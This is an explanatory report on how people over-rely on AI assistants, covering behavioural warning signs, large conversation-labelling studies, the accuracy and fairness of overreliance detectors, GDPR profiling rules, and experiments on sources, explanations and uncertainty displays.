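Product teams can record many of these signals, but someone using AI well can also produce any of them. Davalos and Zhang give the innocent explanations for a large block of text. Most of the other innocent explanations in the table are inferences from how people work, and none of these studies measured how common they are.

| Signal | What it may mean | Innocent explanation |
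|---|---|---|
| The user accepts nearly every suggestion | They are not checking | The suggestions are good, or the user accepts them first and edits or deletes them later |
| The user finishes unusually fast | They skipped the checking | The task was easy, or they know it well |
| The user pastes whole paragraphs several times a minute without editing | They are adopting text they haven't read properly | They are collecting material to check later, or have already read it in the chat |
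| Most of the document appears at once | They have delegated the whole task | They wrote it in another program, dictated it, worked offline or pasted a template |
| The user switches to the chatbot for every small step | They are copying answers one by one | They are comparing each answer with their own |
| The user sends a prompt without reading the task on screen | They have no expectation to compare with the AI's answer | They already know the task or read it elsewhere |
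| The user pauses, then asks the AI about its own answer | They have doubts but rely on the AI to settle them | They are trying to understand the answer, or were interrupted |
| The user never returns to text after adding it | They may not know what it says | They read it carefully the first time and it needed no changes |
| The user opens none of the AI's sources | They are taking its claims on trust | They know the subject, checked elsewhere or have little to lose from an error |
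| The final text closely resembles the AI's | They have adopted its wording or ideas | They corrected the few words that were wrong, or had asked the AI to polish their own draft |

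## What do large samples of conversations reveal?

Studies of real conversations suggest that people question an AI's answers in a minority of their replies, and less often when it has produced a finished document or program. These studies cover tasks that people chose for themselves, which laboratory experiments rarely do. But they can't show how many of the unquestioned answers were wrong, or which users were novices.

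### Labelling conversations without reading them

A company can study millions of conversations by having a language model answer a precise yes-or-no question about each one, such as whether the user asks the AI to explain its reasoning. Analysts then see only totals, for example that the answer was yes in 15% of conversations. Staff couldn't read that many conversations themselves, and most users would object if they tried.

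Models can also look for patterns that nobody thought to ask about. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) describes how Clio, a tool from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does this. One model summarises what the user wanted and leaves out identifying details. Clio then groups similar summaries and discards small groups, such as those with fewer than 50 conversations. Another model describes each remaining group, and a final one checks the description for personal information.

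This keeps strangers from reading about users' illnesses or divorces. But the protection is not mathematically guaranteed, and Annamalai and colleagues showed on a local copy of Clio that private details can still leak into the descriptions.

Because of this privacy, analysts can't open a surprising conversation to check whether the model mislabelled it, or ask the user what happened next. People also disagree about some labels. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) had two people judge whether chatbot users had completed their task by the end of a conversation. The two agreed on 62% of the sample, and a model agreed with one of them on 52% and with the other on 39%. After correcting for the sample having more unusual cases than ordinary traffic, Hicke and Tomlinson estimated that the model would agree with one person on 72% of conversations and with the other on 81%.

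### Fewer questions about finished work

In its *AI Fluency Index*, Anthropic (2026) looked for signs of skilled AI use in 9,830 Claude conversations from one week in January 2026. The index builds on a list of 24 behaviours that Professors Rick Dakan and Joseph Feller developed with the company. Only 11 of these behaviours, such as giving the AI an example of the desired output, are visible in a chat. The other 13, such as being honest with colleagues about the AI's role in the work, happen elsewhere.

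A screening step removed greetings, test messages and small talk. Claude Sonnet 4 then labelled each of the 11 behaviours separately as present or absent in each conversation. A user who questioned one answer out of 30 therefore counts the same as a user who questioned all of them. The results were similar across days of the week and six languages, which suggests the labels are consistent, although the model could still be making the same errors throughout.

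In about 12% of the conversations, the AI produced what Anthropic calls an artifact, such as a document, a piece of code or an interactive tool. The table shows how much more or less common each behaviour was in those conversations than in the rest.

| What the user did | Difference with an artifact (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Clarified the goal | +14.7 |
| Specified a format | +14.5 |
| Gave examples | +13.4 |
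| Refined the work over several messages | +9.7 |
| Identified missing context | −5.2 |
| Checked facts | −3.7 |
| Questioned the AI's reasoning | −3.1 |

With 1,209 artifact conversations and 8,621 others, chance is unlikely to explain even the smallest of these differences. They may arise because people see less need to question work that looks finished. That would fit the study of office professionals, in which the people who produced complete notebooks often didn't understand them.

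Anthropic also suggests two less worrying explanations. Facts may matter less in some of these tasks, such as designing a web page, and users may test the result outside the chat by running the code or showing a draft to a colleague. The extra refining gives the testing explanation some support, since people who find a fault when they run a program will come back for changes. But running a program reveals only some faults, and the circular attrition model ran without errors.

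The index is therefore good evidence that people write fewer critical messages about artifacts, but weaker evidence that they check them less.

### Do follow-up messages make people more critical?

In 85.7% of the conversations, users refined their work over several messages instead of accepting the first response. These conversations contained an average of 2.67 other skilled behaviours, compared with 1.33 in the rest. Users in these conversations were 5.6 times as likely to question the AI's reasoning and four times as likely to identify missing context. Anthropic advises people to treat the first response as a starting point and ask follow-up questions.

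That may be good advice, but these figures don't show that following up makes people more critical. The two overlap, because asking the AI to justify an answer is already a way of following up. Longer conversations also offer more chances to ask. Suppose every follow-up message has a 5% chance of questioning the AI's reasoning. Then

chance of at least one such question = 1 − 0.95ⁿ, where n is the number of follow-up messages

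If each follow-up message had an independent 5% chance of containing a critical question, about 10% of conversations with two follow-ups would contain at least one, compared with 40% of conversations with ten. The users in both groups would be equally critical. Careful people may also both refine and question answers more, as may anyone with a difficult task.

The artifact conversations are a reason to doubt that refining simply causes scrutiny, since users refined more in them but scrutinized less. Similarly, the programmers who kept asking an AI to fix or check their code sent many follow-ups but had the lowest quiz scores. Anthropic acknowledges that its findings are correlations and plans to study whether encouraging longer exchanges leads to more critical evaluation.

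### How often do people check or object?

A later academic study, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026), labelled individual replies instead of whole conversations. It used two public collections of chatbot conversations, ShareChat and WildChat, and found 368,644 cases in which a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. A model labelled a reply as checking if the user asked for evidence or confirmation, as challenging if the user disputed the answer or offered a correction, and as accepting if the user simply carried on.

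Users checked or challenged the answer in 28.7% of these replies. In a sample, a human reviewer agreed with 89% of the model's checking labels and 92% of its challenging labels, but nobody measured how many checks and challenges the model missed.

Scrutiny also varied between conversations. In the most sceptical tenth of those with at least five such replies, users checked or challenged more than 70% of the time. Technical help had a larger share of these conversations (14.0%) than writing (5.2%). This may be because people can easily see when a technical answer has failed, though it could also reflect who asks for technical help.

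The wording of the AI's answer made little difference to whether people checked it. When the AI expressed uncertainty, the ratio of checking to accepting was about 10% higher, after adjusting for topic, length and several other factors. The answers also gave little help to people who wanted to check them. About 32% seemed to appeal to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.3% included a web address. The software that detected these appeals was often wrong, and correcting for its false alarms lowers the 32% to about 21%. Some links may also have been lost when people exported their conversations.

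Neither this study nor Anthropic's index covers typical users. Hicke and Tomlinson compared WildChat with conversations from about 12,000 Microsoft Copilot users and found that proficient, frequent users were heavily overrepresented in WildChat. Anthropic also expects its sample to lean towards early adopters comfortable with AI. Novices at a task may be common in both samples, but people new to AI are probably scarce.

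### Dependence in 1.5 million conversations

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for exchanges with "disempowerment potential", meaning those that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. They also graded four conditions that might make such exchanges more likely, including "reliance and dependency".

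Reliance in this study means needing the AI to function in daily life, which is much narrower than acting on its output. The grade depends mainly on what happens when the AI is unavailable. The frequencies below come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

| Grade | What the conversation shows | Approximate frequency |
|---|---|---|
| None | The AI is one tool among many, and the user manages normally without it | Nearly all conversations |
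| Mild | The user checks with the AI out of habit or feels uneasy without it, but still copes | 1 in 150 |
| Moderate | The user has difficulty functioning without the AI and takes most problems to it first | 1 in 450 to 500 |
| Severe | The user can't function without the AI and has little or no other support | 1 in 2,500 |

These low rates are almost useless for estimating how often people accept an AI's mistakes. Under the grading instructions, even heavy use for coding, research or learning counts as "none" if the user can manage without the AI. The designer who submitted the flawed attrition model would probably have received that grade.

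A separate label for delegated actions also leaves out much of novices' overreliance. It covers only decisions that involve personal or moral values, so a student who submits a science paper written entirely by AI also gets "none", even though this could undermine the student's learning, according to the instructions. The closest match to a novice's problem is an example of mild reliance, in which a student preparing for medical exams feels "weird" studying without the AI.

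The severe rate is also uncertain. A small model first removed conversations that seemed irrelevant, and a larger one, Claude Opus 4.5, graded the remaining 110,233. In a test on 50 conversations, the larger model matched a person's grades exactly 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. That is respectable, but the severe rate of 1 in 2,500 amounts to only about 600 conversations. If the model wrongly graded one in 200 of those 110,233 conversations as severe, it would produce about 550 false cases, and a test on 50 conversations is too small to rule that out. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their rates as precise.

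Conversations with higher reliance grades were more likely to have moderate or severe disempowerment potential. Part of this link comes from overlapping definitions. Being unable to make basic decisions without the AI is a sign of both severe reliance and severe potential for distorted actions, so the same sentence from a user can raise both grades.

Sharma and colleagues also examined a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a larger share of thumbs up than average. The comparison covered distorted beliefs, values and actions, but not reliance.

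Ratings fell below average when users seemed to have acted on the AI's advice against their own values. This is unsurprising because regret was one of the signs the model used to identify these cases. Ratings stayed above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they hadn't noticed the error. But Anthropic cautions that people who leave ratings may differ from other users and tend to rate very good or very bad conversations.

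### What would show whether novices overrely?

Conversation labels don't show whether the AI was wrong or how much the user knew. Suppose 100 experts and 100 novices each receive one answer, and 20 answers in each group are wrong.

| | Experts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers challenged | 16 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Right answers challenged | 4 of 80 | 16 of 80 |
| All answers challenged | 20% | 20% |
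| Errors accepted | 4 | 16 |

The two groups challenge the assistant the same number of times, but the novices accept four times as many of its errors and reject four times as many of its correct answers. Encouraging novices to object more often might therefore not help.

Transcripts also miss any checking that people do outside the chat, which may be common. In a survey reported in *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68.0% of participants said they always verify factual content from chatbots, and 8.5% said they rarely verify anything. People may overstate how much they verify, as many of the novice office workers did when they rated their own involvement. Recording what people do is more reliable. In the experiment in *The Decision to Verify* (2026), researchers logged the web pages that participants visited and compared how often they agreed with the chatbot when it was right and when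 it was wrong.

Experience with AI is easier to measure than knowledge of the task, but it can't stand in for it. In its *Learning curves* report, Anthropic (March 2026) found that people who had signed up for Claude at least six months earlier were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation than newer users. Among people doing similar tasks, the gap was about 3 points. Claude itself judged success, so a conversation in which a novice happily accepted a wrong answer could count as successful. People who found Claude unhelpful may also have stopped using it within six months.

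Another Anthropic study, of its coding tool Claude Code, estimated users' knowledge of the subject from their sessions. More knowledgeable users succeeded more often, although the gap between intermediate users and experts was modest. The measure of success drew partly on evidence such as passing tests, which is better than a model's opinion but doesn't show whether users noticed the AI's mistakes.

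To learn about novices, a company could invite users to take a short test of the subject before they start and to share their conversations and finished work. Specialists could then mark the AI's answers and count the errors that novices and experts failed to catch. Asking for consent would shrink the sample and may skew it towards people who are less worried about what their conversations reveal. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026), a study of emotional dependence on AI companions, drew on an earlier survey of 303 users, of whom 167 agreed to donate conversations and 130 provided usable transcripts.

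According to *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), most conversation studies measure only immediate results, such as whether the user completed the task. A later test without AI would show whether novices had learned anything.

The company would also need to follow the same people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson found that Copilot users as a group began writing longer and more complex messages during 2024, but individual users changed much less. Most of the shift came from differences between new users and earlier ones. A rising rate of fact-checking could mean that more careful people had joined, while the novices already using the product checked no more than before.

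## How can a team tell whether a warning sign is right?

A monitoring system flags sessions that may involve novice overreliance. Each flag combines two guesses, that the user knows little about the task and that they accepted an error. A team can check both guesses with volunteers by testing their knowledge of the task and giving them AI output with known mistakes. But unless accepted errors are common, even a fairly good detector will be wrong about most of the sessions it flags. Flags are therefore better for comparing groups of users than for judging one person.

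### Is the user a novice?

Asking users how much they know is quick, and the question can cover the exact task, but the answers are unreliable. In *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2025), people recruited online rated their knowledge of a product such as laptops or bicycles, took a short factual test on it, and then chatted with a shopping assistant to find the item that fitted a story. Across 515 conversations, self-ratings and test scores were only weakly related, and many people who called themselves intermediates or experts scored badly.

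Kostric and colleagues prefer the test because high scorers found the right item more often than low scorers (40.4% vs. 35.9%), while self-described experts did worse than self-described novices (36.4% vs. 44.4%). Each score group had only about 100 people, so the first gap could easily be due to chance. A better reason to prefer a test is that it measures knowledge directly. Quiz results were also the better guide among the novice engineers with the faulty script. However, a test takes users' time and covers only its own topic.

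Estimating expertise from job role requires no effort from the user. In *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this for an AI assistant for business software by asking experts how much a typical person in each role would know about each part of the product. This method assigns everyone with the same job the same level of expertise, and the researchers did not test whether the levels were right. They could be far off, as the senior novices in the attrition-model study show.

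A user's past behaviour can help a team judge a warning sign if it concerns the same subject. In *ExPerT*, Park, Tark and Gong (2026) had 40 students ask a chatbot a total of 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, and rate their own expertise on five levels for each question. A language model estimated these ratings. When it was given ten earlier questions from the same student with their ratings, its estimates from the wording were off by 0.49 levels on average. Adding the student's typing rhythm reduced the average error to 0.40 levels.

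A method modelled on Microsoft's had no examples of a student's earlier self-ratings and was off by 1.31 levels. Students rated themselves novices on about half of the questions, so guessing "novice" every time would have been off by only 0.95. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from knowing the earlier ratings. The model was also predicting only self-ratings, which may not match what the students knew.

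### What does the wording of a prompt reveal?

Microsoft has used language models to label users' expertise in large numbers of chats. In *Engagement, user expertise, and satisfaction*, the labels run from novice (no familiarity with the topic) to expert (deep and comprehensive understanding). *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4 Turbo to label users based only on their side of 25,033 Bing Copilot conversations. The model labelled 63.9% of the users novices and 1.6% experts.

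To check the labels, three of the researchers each rated 50 conversations, using three levels because they found five too hard to tell apart. They agreed with the model at least 70% of the time, but this is limited evidence that the labels are accurate. The model had put 76.5% of users in the bottom two levels, so if the researchers' ratings were similarly lopsided, calling everyone a beginner would have matched them about as often.

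The approach has done worse in other tests. In the shopping study, the best model sorted people into three groups and was right for 52% of them. The middle group, "intermediate", covered roughly the middle 60% of test scores, so labeling everyone intermediate might have been just as accurate. Experts mentioned 9.0 specific product features per conversation, compared with 6.8 for novices, but the model could not use such differences to label people reliably.

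Li and colleagues adapted Microsoft's instructions so that a model rated single questions, scoring a novice 0, an intermediate user 1 and an expert 2. Questions from intermediate users averaged 0.43 and questions from experts 0.53, so the model rated both groups far too low and barely distinguished between them. One reason is that experts ask short, basic questions too. Novices can also paste in technical terms they don't understand.

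Asking a follow-up question gives a model more evidence of a user's expertise. Cao and Huang (2026), in *Clarify User Expertise*, built an assistant that asks users an average of 1.2 questions about their knowledge before it answers. In tests with human participants, it then identified the correct level of expertise, out of five, 56% to 77% of the time, compared with 16% to 20% for a method that asked nothing. But the participants were playing roles. For each question put to the assistant, the researchers assigned the participant a level and a list of what someone at that level would know, so the question's wording gave little indication of the level. The experiment therefore probably underestimates how accurate guessing would be with real users and overestimates how accurate asking would be.

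Some classifiers also mix up the two guesses. In Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), Claude rated users' expertise in about 400,000 coding sessions. Claude considered how precise their instructions were, what they asked it to verify, and whether they corrected it more than it corrected them. These are sensible signs, but a user who misses an error will look less expert as a result. A team therefore can't use such a rating to test whether novices accept more errors, and a flag that combines the rating with a lack of objections counts the same evidence twice.

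Such labels can still describe groups, for example by showing which topics apparent novices ask about, but they are less suited to following people over time. Microsoft found that the share of novices' chats that involved complex tasks rose from about 36% to 67% between January and August 2024, and concluded that novices were "learning and adapting quickly". But the label applied to each chat rather than to each person, so the August novices may have been different people from the January ones. Anyone who had learned a subject well would have dropped out of the novice group.

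### Did the user accept an error?

The most direct check is a known-error test with users who have agreed to take part. The team gives them tasks like their usual ones, with a mix of AI outputs it knows to be right or wrong. It counts how many wrong outputs users accept and how many right ones they reject. Running the warning-sign detector on the same sessions shows how many accepted errors it catches and how often it flags sessions with no accepted errors.

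The planted errors have to be realistic. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* tested AI reviewers on 100 errors planted in ten research papers. The first set was so basic that the models caught it easily, and making good errors required deleting information as well as inserting mistakes. If a panel saw only crude errors, everyone on it would look careful. The team could avoid this by reusing mistakes its assistant has actually made, including important omissions.

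Measuring how reliably one person catches errors takes a long test. Someone who catches 70% of errors in the long run will usually catch between four and nine out of ten, but between 61 and 79 out of 100. A panel can measure a group's rate fairly quickly because it combines results from many people. Volunteers may check more carefully than usual, though, particularly if they know that some outputs are wrong.

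A second method, tracing, starts from a real mistake. When a customer complaint or a crashed program reveals that an output was wrong, the team looks up who received it and whether they kept it. This covers ordinary work with real consequences, but only errors that come to light, and the errors novices miss may stay hidden. The team also has to count the people who rejected the same output, which product logs may not show. Anthropic, for example, could not tell whether people later used or discarded the code from a session.

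*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends auditing a sample of the cases in which people agreed with an AI, to check whether they are approving everything. Specialists who recheck accepted outputs can find errors that nobody has reported. Rechecking takes expert time, so it suits small samples.

Delayed tests measure whether people have learned to do a task without AI, by giving them a similar task to do on their own days or weeks after a session. The result can't confirm a particular flag, because accepting an AI error doesn't determine whether someone learns the task. Delayed tests are most useful for students and trainees. They also require a test before the session, because people with low scores may have started with less knowledge.

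*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 1,503 people in the United States. Many said they checked AI output, but such answers can't confirm or rule out a particular warning sign.

### Can a team plant errors in the live product?

Airport security has long tested screeners during real work. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing Threat Image Projection, a system that inserts fictional images of guns and other threats into X-ray scans of baggage and records how screeners respond. QinetiQ's *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)* says the company has supported a regulated British scheme for more than 20 years.

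Screeners are more likely to miss real threats because they are rare, so fake threat images give them practice as well as a score. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* (Hofer and Schwaninger, 2005) describes how screeners learn from a message whether they have spotted a fake image, missed one, or raised an alarm when none was present. A reliable score for one screener takes about 100 fake images, and they must be difficult enough.

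Users of a good AI assistant may also stop looking for mistakes, because it makes few. But missing a false gun makes a bag no more dangerous, whereas a false dose or legal deadline that a user misses stays in their work. A correction a minute later may come after they have sent the email or closed the page, and it can't reach everyone they forwarded the text to. Novices would be hurt most, because they miss the most errors.

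Screeners are also trained staff who are routinely tested this way, while most users of an assistant never agreed to receive false answers. Users who discovered the practice might reasonably start to doubt correct answers too. Planting errors is easier to defend in a separate practice area, where people know that some answers are wrong and see the corrections before they can copy anything. Such an area is close to a consenting panel, and it loses some of the realism that makes live testing attractive.

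### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a company has 10,000 sessions, and in 8% of them the user accepted an error from the AI. The company's detector catches 70% of these sessions and wrongly flags 15% of the others. These figures are invented, but a detector this accurate would be respectable.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted error | 560 | 240 | 800 |
| No accepted error | 1,380 | 7,820 | 9,200 |
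| Total | 1,940 | 8,060 | 10,000 |

share of flags that are right = 560 ÷ (560 + 1,380) ≈ 29%

Most flags are wrong because sessions without an accepted error are much more common than sessions with one. If 70% of the 560 sessions involved novices, only 392 flags, about 20% of the total, would correctly identify a novice who accepted an error.

With a stricter detector, a larger share of flags are right, but more accepted errors are missed. If the detector caught only 40% of the 800 accepted errors and wrongly flagged just 2% of the other sessions, 320 flags would be right and 184 wrong, so 63% would be right. It would miss the other 480 accepted errors.

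Repeated use makes flags even less fair to individuals. At the original settings, if each session carries an independent 15% risk of a false flag, someone who completes 20 sessions without accepting any errors has a 96% chance of being flagged at least once. A manager who treated one flag as a sign of carelessness would suspect nearly everyone who had completed that many sessions.

The same flags can help a team choose which sessions to audit. Specialists who recheck 200 flagged sessions would find about 58 accepted errors, compared with 16 in 200 sessions chosen at random. They should also recheck some unflagged sessions, because otherwise they would find none of the 240 errors that the detector missed.

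Flags can also measure a group, if the team knows the detector's error rates from a panel:

accepted-error rate = (flag rate − false-flag rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-flag rate)

In this example, that gives (19.4% − 15%) ÷ (70% − 15%) = 8%, which is the true figure. If the team had measured the false-flag rate as 17% instead of 15%, it would have got 4.5%. Measuring that rate to within one percentage point takes about 4,900 sessions known to be clean, which is more than most panels could supply.

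Comparing two groups depends less on knowing the exact false-flag rate. If a redesigned product lowered the flag rate from 19.4% to 17.2%, accepted errors would have fallen by about 4 percentage points whether the false-flag rate was 15% or 17%. Randomly assigning users to the old and new versions would rule out most differences between the users as the cause. The redesign could still change the flag rate without improving how well people check, for example by leading them to paste shorter passages.

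### Who gets flagged unfairly?

All of this assumes that the detector makes the same mistakes for everyone. Suppose it wrongly flags 25% of clean sessions for people writing in a second language, who, like everyone else, accept errors in 8% of sessions. It would flag 28.6% of their sessions, and only about 20% of those flags would be right. If the team used the formula with the usual 15% false-alarm rate, it would conclude that they accept errors in about 25% of sessions, about three times the true figure.

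Nobody appears to have measured such a gap in a detector of overreliance, but there are good reasons to expect one. Simple vocabulary and short sentences can make a second-language writer look like a novice. Kostric and colleagues note that language proficiency could be mistaken for knowledge of the subject, and recruited only people whose first or main language was English. Palta and colleagues studied only English conversations. Second-language writers may also paste in whole drafts that they wrote and an AI polished.

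Disabled users' activity can look unusual for reasons other than overreliance. Someone who dictates may enter a whole paragraph at once, and someone who uses a screen reader may read a page closely without scrolling or moving a mouse. Park and colleagues warn that motor impairments, unfamiliar devices and tiredness can change typing rhythm.

The best check is to measure false flags separately for each group, using volunteers who choose to share their first language or whether they use assistive technology. Small groups need extra recruiting, because a panel of 200 might otherwise include only two or three screen-reader users. Leaving out keystroke timing would avoid one source of bias, and it would reduce accuracy only slightly if the small benefit from timing among the 40 students is typical.

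### What do privacy rules allow?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines profiling as the automated processing of personal data to evaluate something about a person. Its examples, in Article 4, include performance at work, reliability and behaviour. A system that labels an identifiable user a novice, or prone to overreliance, almost certainly fits that definition.

Profiling is legal, but the company needs a lawful basis for it, must tell people about it, and may keep only the data it needs. People can object to profiling that rests on the company's legitimate interests. If the risks are likely to be high, the company must assess them in advance. Article 22 restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. It could cover dismissing a worker or failing a student because of a flag. Health data, which could include a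 disability inferred from typing, has stronger protection.

Under the GDPR, a company that collects data for one purpose can't simply reuse it for an incompatible one. Microsoft's *Semantic Telemetry* describes its chat measurements as a way to understand users and to explain business figures such as retention and advertising revenue. Using product statistics like these to appraise staff would need its own justification.

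Consent is a weak basis for collecting employees' data, because employees may not feel free to refuse. The European Data Protection Board takes this view in its guidance on consent. Employees may also feel unable to refuse to join a panel, so an employer should let them decline without giving a reason and without their manager finding out.

If managers can see individual flags, employees have a reason to hide their AI use or to stop asking beginners' questions. The flags would then become less accurate, and some novices would lose help they need. A safer system would give employers only totals for groups large enough to conceal individuals, delete session data once the team has checked it, and let users see and dispute anything inferred about them.

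Totals also hide mislabelled conversations. Anthropic ran into this problem in 2026 when it let three outside research groups study roughly 250,000 conversations only through summaries. The researchers first tried their questions on WildChat, a dataset of chats they could read. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, which involve less casual and creative use. Testing questions on a panel of the product's own users, who have agreed to let researchers read their sessions, would give a closer match.

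## Which design changes reduce overreliance, and for whom?

Adding links to reliable sources is one of the best-supported ways to reduce overreliance. In the main experiment, links made people less likely to accept an AI's wrong answers and more likely to accept its right ones, although the effect was modest and most participants never opened a link. Explanations tend to make people agree with the AI whether it is right or wrong. Warnings and forced pauses can make people less likely to follow good advice as well as bad. Few experiments have compared how novices and experts respond to the same design.

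### A framework for product teams

Microsoft's *Overreliance on AI Risk Identification and Mitigation Framework* (Passi, Dhanorkar and colleagues, 2025) covers products whose answers draw on a reliable source, such as a company database. Teams first assess three risk factors: the AI's mistakes, the impact if users accept them, and the users' characteristics. They then aim to give users realistic expectations, signal when to check the output, and make checking easier.

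Suppose a company makes a payroll assistant for small firms, and many of its users have never run a payroll. The assistant reads a firm's policies and works out how much to pay an employee who has been off sick.

| Part of the framework | For the payroll assistant |
|---|---|
| Risk: AI mistakes | It sometimes misses an exception, such as a separate rule for part-time staff, and gives a plausible but wrong amount |
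| Risk: impact | An employee gets too little pay, perhaps for months |
| Risk: user characteristics | Beginners don't know which exceptions exist |
| Goal: realistic expectations | Tell new users that the assistant can miss exceptions, and show them an example |
| Goal: signals about when to check | Mark any calculation that depends on a rule with exceptions |
| Goal: easier checking | Show the rule beside the figures the assistant took from it |

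Microsoft gives a similar example, a document generator for people who are new to their jobs. Microsoft also points out that rare mistakes may be harder to detect, so beginners may become more likely to miss each remaining error as the payroll assistant improves.

The framework helps a team see where beginners are at risk, but it doesn't show which remedies work. Microsoft warns that many remedies can backfire and tells teams to test them with users. In their April 2026 review of 22 experiments, Raees and Papangelis counted seven positive effects on appropriate reliance, five negative effects and six cases with no clear effect.

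That tally isn't a success rate for design changes, because the negative influences include things that aren't design changes, such as difficult tasks and a poor first impression of the AI. Among the designs, second opinions and steps that make people think had positive effects. Showing the AI's uncertainty had no clear effect, and neither did two common types of explanation, one based on similar examples and the other on the features behind a prediction. Because nearly all the experiments used lay people, the tally can't show whether experts need different designs.

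### Explanations and sources

An explanation might help users find a flaw in the AI's reasoning, and a source lets them compare the answer with something the AI didn't write. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested both with 308 US adults. Each person answered eight hard factual questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. The researchers had prepared the AI's answers, and half of them were wrong.

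| What came with the AI's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Links to sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

People agreed with the bare wrong answers more than with the bare right ones because the researchers picked questions that most people get wrong. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the percentages.

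Explanations reduced underreliance but increased overreliance. They also made people less inclined to ask follow-up questions. When the AI was wrong, 28% of people given an explanation said they would probably ask one, compared with 65% of those given only an answer.

Sources reduced both problems. They cut agreement with wrong answers by ten percentage points, but adding an explanation reversed most of that reduction. Many chatbots give both sources and explanations, so their users may get little protection from the sources.

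Of the 308 people given source links, 189 never opened one. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer only 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who had sources but didn't open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the difference may not be due entirely to the links.

These sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate, which is close to the best case. Biswas and Lin cite an earlier experiment in which citations increased trust even when they gave weak support, so a link can reassure users who never open it.

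Kim and colleagues also found that people noticed some contradictions. One explanation included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its figures were 213 million out of 430 million, or about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% when it didn't. Only three of the twelve wrong explanations had a contradiction, so those three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways too.

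A product could search for contradictions like this and highlight them. That might suit novices, who can notice that 213 is about half of 430 without knowing any geography. But it would miss the many errors that involve no contradiction, for example if the payroll assistant applied the same wrong rule every time.

The experiment did not compare novices with experts, and the dermatology study can't provide that comparison because its lay people and physicians did different tasks.

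### Warnings and signs of uncertainty

If an AI could show which of its answers were doubtful, users could check only those. Before 2025, researchers found that phrases such as "I'm not sure, but..." reduced overreliance on wrong answers, although Welzel and Vincent note that the effect depended on the wording. Later experiments give less reason to expect such signals to help.

In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) showed 5,151 AI users in the United States one chatbot answer each, about gardening, mathematics or medicine. Some answers were badly wrong, including one that gave a starting dose of a blood-pressure drug five times too high. People rated the accuracy of answers marked high-confidence at 3.77 out of 5 and answers marked low-confidence at 3.62. The study measured opinions of a single screenshot, so it can't show whether people would have acted on the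 answer.

People also disagree about what an AI's confidence means. In interviews with eight users, some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate. One thought high confidence meant the AI had done the checking: "you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that".

In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) measured what people did with this information. They gave 192 graduates without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions and an AI that was right on half of them. Participants could open the AI's links or search the web before answering. The table shows estimates from the researchers' statistical models.

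| How the AI's uncertainty appeared | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| A diagram with a score for each step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Shading on uncertain words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

No format improved accuracy. Word shading increased agreement from 67.4% to 73.0%, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. People may have agreed more because they assumed the unshaded words were reliable. But the shading showed how probable each word was according to the model, which is different from how likely the claim was to be true. A model can assign a high probability to a wrong dose, and a lower one to a correct word that has a common synonym.

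The diagram led people to check less. They opened links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% when they saw no uncertainty information, and also searched the web less. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge the answer without outside help. But accuracy didn't improve, so the diagram may just as well have made people feel they had already checked. The three formats also looked very different, so their appearance may have mattered as much as their level of detail.

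General warnings have a similar weakness. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes" (2026)*, people who saw warnings about using AI for health information trusted it less. But they were no more confident about deciding when to use it (3.85 out of 5, compared with 3.97 for people who saw no warning).

A reminder to check did better in an experiment reported in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024). The 400 participants answered two hard logic questions from a law school admission test on their own, then answered again after seeing advice from GPT-4o in one of four forms. The table covers only cases where the person's first answer differed from the AI's.

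| Form of the advice | Followed it when it was right | Followed it when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer with reasoning | 66% | 56% |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| With reasoning but no final answer | 58% | 37% |

Only the reminder significantly improved the ratio of following right advice to following wrong advice. Highlighting words and leaving out the final answer protected people more from wrong advice, but also seemed to make people reject more right advice. That increase in underreliance could be due to chance, but if it is real, it would matter a great deal with an AI that is usually right.

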